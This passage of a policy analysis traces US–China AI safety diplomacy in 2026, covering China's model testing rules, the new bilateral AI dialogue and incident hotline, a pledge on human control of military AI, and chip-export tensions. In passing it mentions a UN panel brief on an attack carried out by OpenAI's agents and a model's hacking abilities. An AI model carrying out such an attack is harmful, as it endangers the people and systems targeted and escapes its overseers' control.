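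China's requirements for its companies are better evidence of influence. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a system of compulsory registration and testing for AI models, so regulators already have the means to demand tests for dangerous abilities. In the ChinaTalk conversation two months earlier, however, Sheehan said that Chinese developers' testing for the most serious risks was far below the level of American companies', partly, he thought, because they had so many other government requirements to meet.

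This may be changing. A standards group on AI safety formed in early 2026 under Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Lab does a lot of safety research, and regulators are developing safeguards for AI agents. If the group's standards require tests for loss of control, that would be much stronger evidence of a change of mind than anything China has published so far.

### The US–China talks of 2026

China and the United States agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. The American side seems to have wanted it more. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, recalled in the ChinaTalk conversation that Beijing at first gave the idea a "cold shoulder", partly because it was angry about American limits on chip exports. Beijing changed its mind once it saw that it had little to lose.

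The Trump administration had mocked AI safety until Anthropic began briefing officials on its Mythos model in the spring of 2026. The model's abilities, especially in hacking, convinced them that the danger was already real. Sheehan had the impression, which he said was not based on inside information, that Washington had put AI on the agenda in May. If so, Mythos prompted Washington to do this within about a month, after two editions of the International AI Safety Report had not. Gewirtz and Sheehan are both American, and there is no comparable account from the Chinese side.

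The first talks, held in New York on 20 September, came under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Economic officials led both delegations, Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the United States (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other of incidents. Another round is due in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

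Neither government's public statements cite an assessment. The UN panel published its brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents the day after the New York talks, when it would have been very topical. A week later, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the new dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide. In the account in Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the spokesman said that the UN should be the main channel but did not mention the panel. The Americans had an obvious reason to avoid citing the panel, because they had voted against its membership.

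The attack may have made a channel for reporting incidents seem more urgent, but people were already discussing an AI hotline before the May summit. In November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This goal fits both assessments, which describe weaknesses in testing. But Sheehan had recommended much the same exchange in July, and American officials are at least as likely to have got the idea from policy advisers like him as from the assessments.

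Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* suggests that Xi's unusually warm welcome was meant to stop the dispute from getting worse. His appeal for cooperation on AI safety may have served the same purpose. Sheehan had warned against letting China use the dialogue to offer safety measures in return for chips, and holding it under the trade talks makes that more likely.

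After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must be involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The pledge does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is very unlikely to have come from the UN panel, because the panel's mandate excludes military AI.

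Neither government seems to have announced that the separate November round took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they still have to settle tariffs and their trade truce.
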